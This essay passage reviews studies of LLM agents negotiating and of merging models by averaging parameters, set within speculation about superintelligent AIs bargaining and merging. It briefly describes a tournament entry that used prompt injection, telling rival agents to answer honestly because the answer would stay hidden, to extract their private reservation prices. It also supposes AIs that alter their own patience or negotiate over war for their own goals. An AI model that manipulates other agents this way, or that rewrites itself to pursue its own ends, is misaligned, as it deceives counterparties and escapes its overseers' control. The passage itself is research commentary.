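Most bargaining experiments assign the AIs a goal, so they don't test what the AIs themselves want. The largest is a tournament described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). In the first version of the study, 253 people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, and every agent faced every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The final version covers more than 180,000 and, according to MIT Sloan, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

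All the agents in the first version ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came from the instructions. Agents instructed to be warm and friendly reached agreement more often, but they got less from the deals they made, while dominant agents got more. This is a mild form of the trade-off in Rasmusen's model, where a tougher stance wins a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely.

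One entry, Inject+Voss, did well with a method that would rarely work on a person. It told the other agent to answer honestly because the answer would stay hidden. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that AI agents can prepare more thoroughly than humans but are easy to trick into revealing private information. An agent that leaks its lowest acceptable price loses money, but leaks could also prevent some conflicts, such as the war over 100 tonnes of metal that began because one AI knew its own strength and the other didn't.

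*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) compares the deals AI buyers and sellers reach with a theoretical benchmark, the Nash solution. In a simple sale, this is the price halfway between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) used a harder game. The buyer knows more about demand than the seller, and the two take turns proposing a quantity and a payment. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, using the game's equilibrium as their benchmark. The equilibrium is the outcome when both sides play as well as possible given what they know.

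The models reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the available gains, before accounting for delay. This is some evidence that AIs will find deals near the Pareto frontier. However, they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and under the game's rules this delay eliminated between 21 and 34 percent of the possible gains. A few extra rounds would matter little to AIs that care about total value over all time, but they might matter in an arms race.

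The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the strongest. Bargaining theory assumes that nobody accepts a deal worse than their disagreement point, and only the better models reliably met that condition.

### Does the stronger model get more?

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for Anthropic's employees and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company secretly varied the model across four versions of the market, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. In two versions, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with the stronger model got better terms, and according to the article's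 headline, those who got worse terms didn't notice.

Liang and Xu also found that more capable models bargained better within one company's range. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. This advantage disappeared across companies. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable, yet it kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. When models played against themselves, the buyer's average share was 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Nothing in the game explains these differences, which look like habits from training.

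Among the factors that the experiment varied, the two sides' patience, set by discount rates that the prompts announced to both, explained 90 percent of the variation in how the gains were divided. Rubinstein's model likewise gives the more patient side the larger share. His model treats patience as a fact about the bargainer, but an AI agent's patience can be set by its instructions. A company that loses money every day can tell its agent to act as though it could wait indefinitely. An AI that could alter itself could likewise set its own patience before merger talks, and a rival would have to work out whether that patience was real.

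Other experiments suggest that agents make little use of what they know about the other side. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what the other side valued in a deal with several parts. The agents described those preferences accurately, but rarely used them to get more of what mattered to their own side. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on how much each side valued each part. In the iron and tin case, the agents would settle near the first division mentioned. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession made their moves look more strategic but didn't make the agreements more efficient.

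Conceding too readily doesn't help either. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), cautious buyers that conceded a lot got the smallest share of the gains and made the fewest deals. This seems to conflict with the tournament's finding that warm agents reach agreement more often, although an agent can be warm without making large concessions.

None of these experiments includes the features that make a merger dangerous. The agents bargain over payoffs that someone else assigned, and they lose little by walking away. They have no weapons and no way to bind themselves to a threat. They don't hand over all their resources at the end, so a bad deal loses them only a few dollars or some points. A model that splits a surplus sensibly under these conditions might behave very differently when failing to agree means war and the goals are its own. But habits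 such as following the first offer could do real damage if they lasted until AIs negotiated over something important.

### Averaging the parameters of two models

Researchers can already merge models in a literal sense. *Rewarded soups* (2023) introduced a method for combining models trained on different rewards, the scores that tell a model during training how good its output is. A developer makes copies of one model and trains each further on a different reward. The developer then averages the copies, parameter by parameter:

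θ = λ × θ₁ + (1 − λ) × θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of parameters, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Changing λ produces a range of compromises without further training. In the paper's experiments, these compromises lay on or near the Pareto frontier for the rewards.

This resembles the merged successor, but λ isn't a weight on utility. Suppose a model has a single parameter. One reward is highest when the parameter is 0, the other when it is 10, and each falls with the square of the distance from its best point. If the rewards have equal weights, the best compromise is 5, which is also the plain average. If the first reward falls four times as fast, the best compromise under equal weights is 2. The plain average is still 5, which is now the best choice only if the first reward has a weight of 0.2 and the second 0.8. Two AIs that agreed to average their parameters "50-50" could therefore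 be agreeing to a deal that strongly favors one of them.

In a real network, averaging two copies' parameters may not produce a sensible compromise, because parameters interact. For example, suppose a tiny network outputs the product of its two parameters. A copy with parameters 1 and 3 and a copy with parameters 3 and 1 both output 3, but their average has parameters 2 and 2 and outputs 4. Copies that stay close to a common starting point mostly avoid this problem.

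Later work has found limits of both kinds. *Merge and Guide* (2025) points out that combining skills is easier than combining conflicting objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Mathematics and coding, for example, interfere with each other only a little, while making a model more harmless often makes it somewhat less helpful. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) accordingly treats the choice of mixture as a search for the Pareto frontier. The developer has to build and test each candidate because no formula gives the answer.

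*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compared models made by averaging parameters with models trained directly for a chosen weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness, which is close to testing whether averaging maximizes the weighted sum. The averaged models often nearly matched the directly trained ones, and on a combined measure they beat picking the nearest existing model. But at a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, the averaged model fell well short of the one trained for that weight. The paper describes merging as a heuristic for interpolation that doesn't optimize for the target.

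Parameter averaging also requires two networks of the same design. Rival developers' AIs may have different numbers of parameters in different arrangements, in which case their parameters couldn't be averaged. Superintelligences could instead train a new system on the agreed goal, as the makers of Consensus-1 do, though they would then face the separate problem of verified replacement. The weaknesses of parameter averaging are therefore only weak evidence against mergers in general. The experiments also leave out bargaining, because one developer owns both models and chooses λ.

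These experiments do point to a difficulty that real rivals would face if they tried to combine existing AIs. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) finds that models trained on a single objective each often merge badly because they drift too far apart during training. The paper's solution is to train each model on a mixture that favours its own objective but includes the others. The merged models then come close to the performance of the specialist models on every objective. For a single developer, this is simply a better training method. But a paperclip AI that used it would have to start caring about thumbtacks before the merger, and if the deal then fell through, it would be left with part of its rival's goal.
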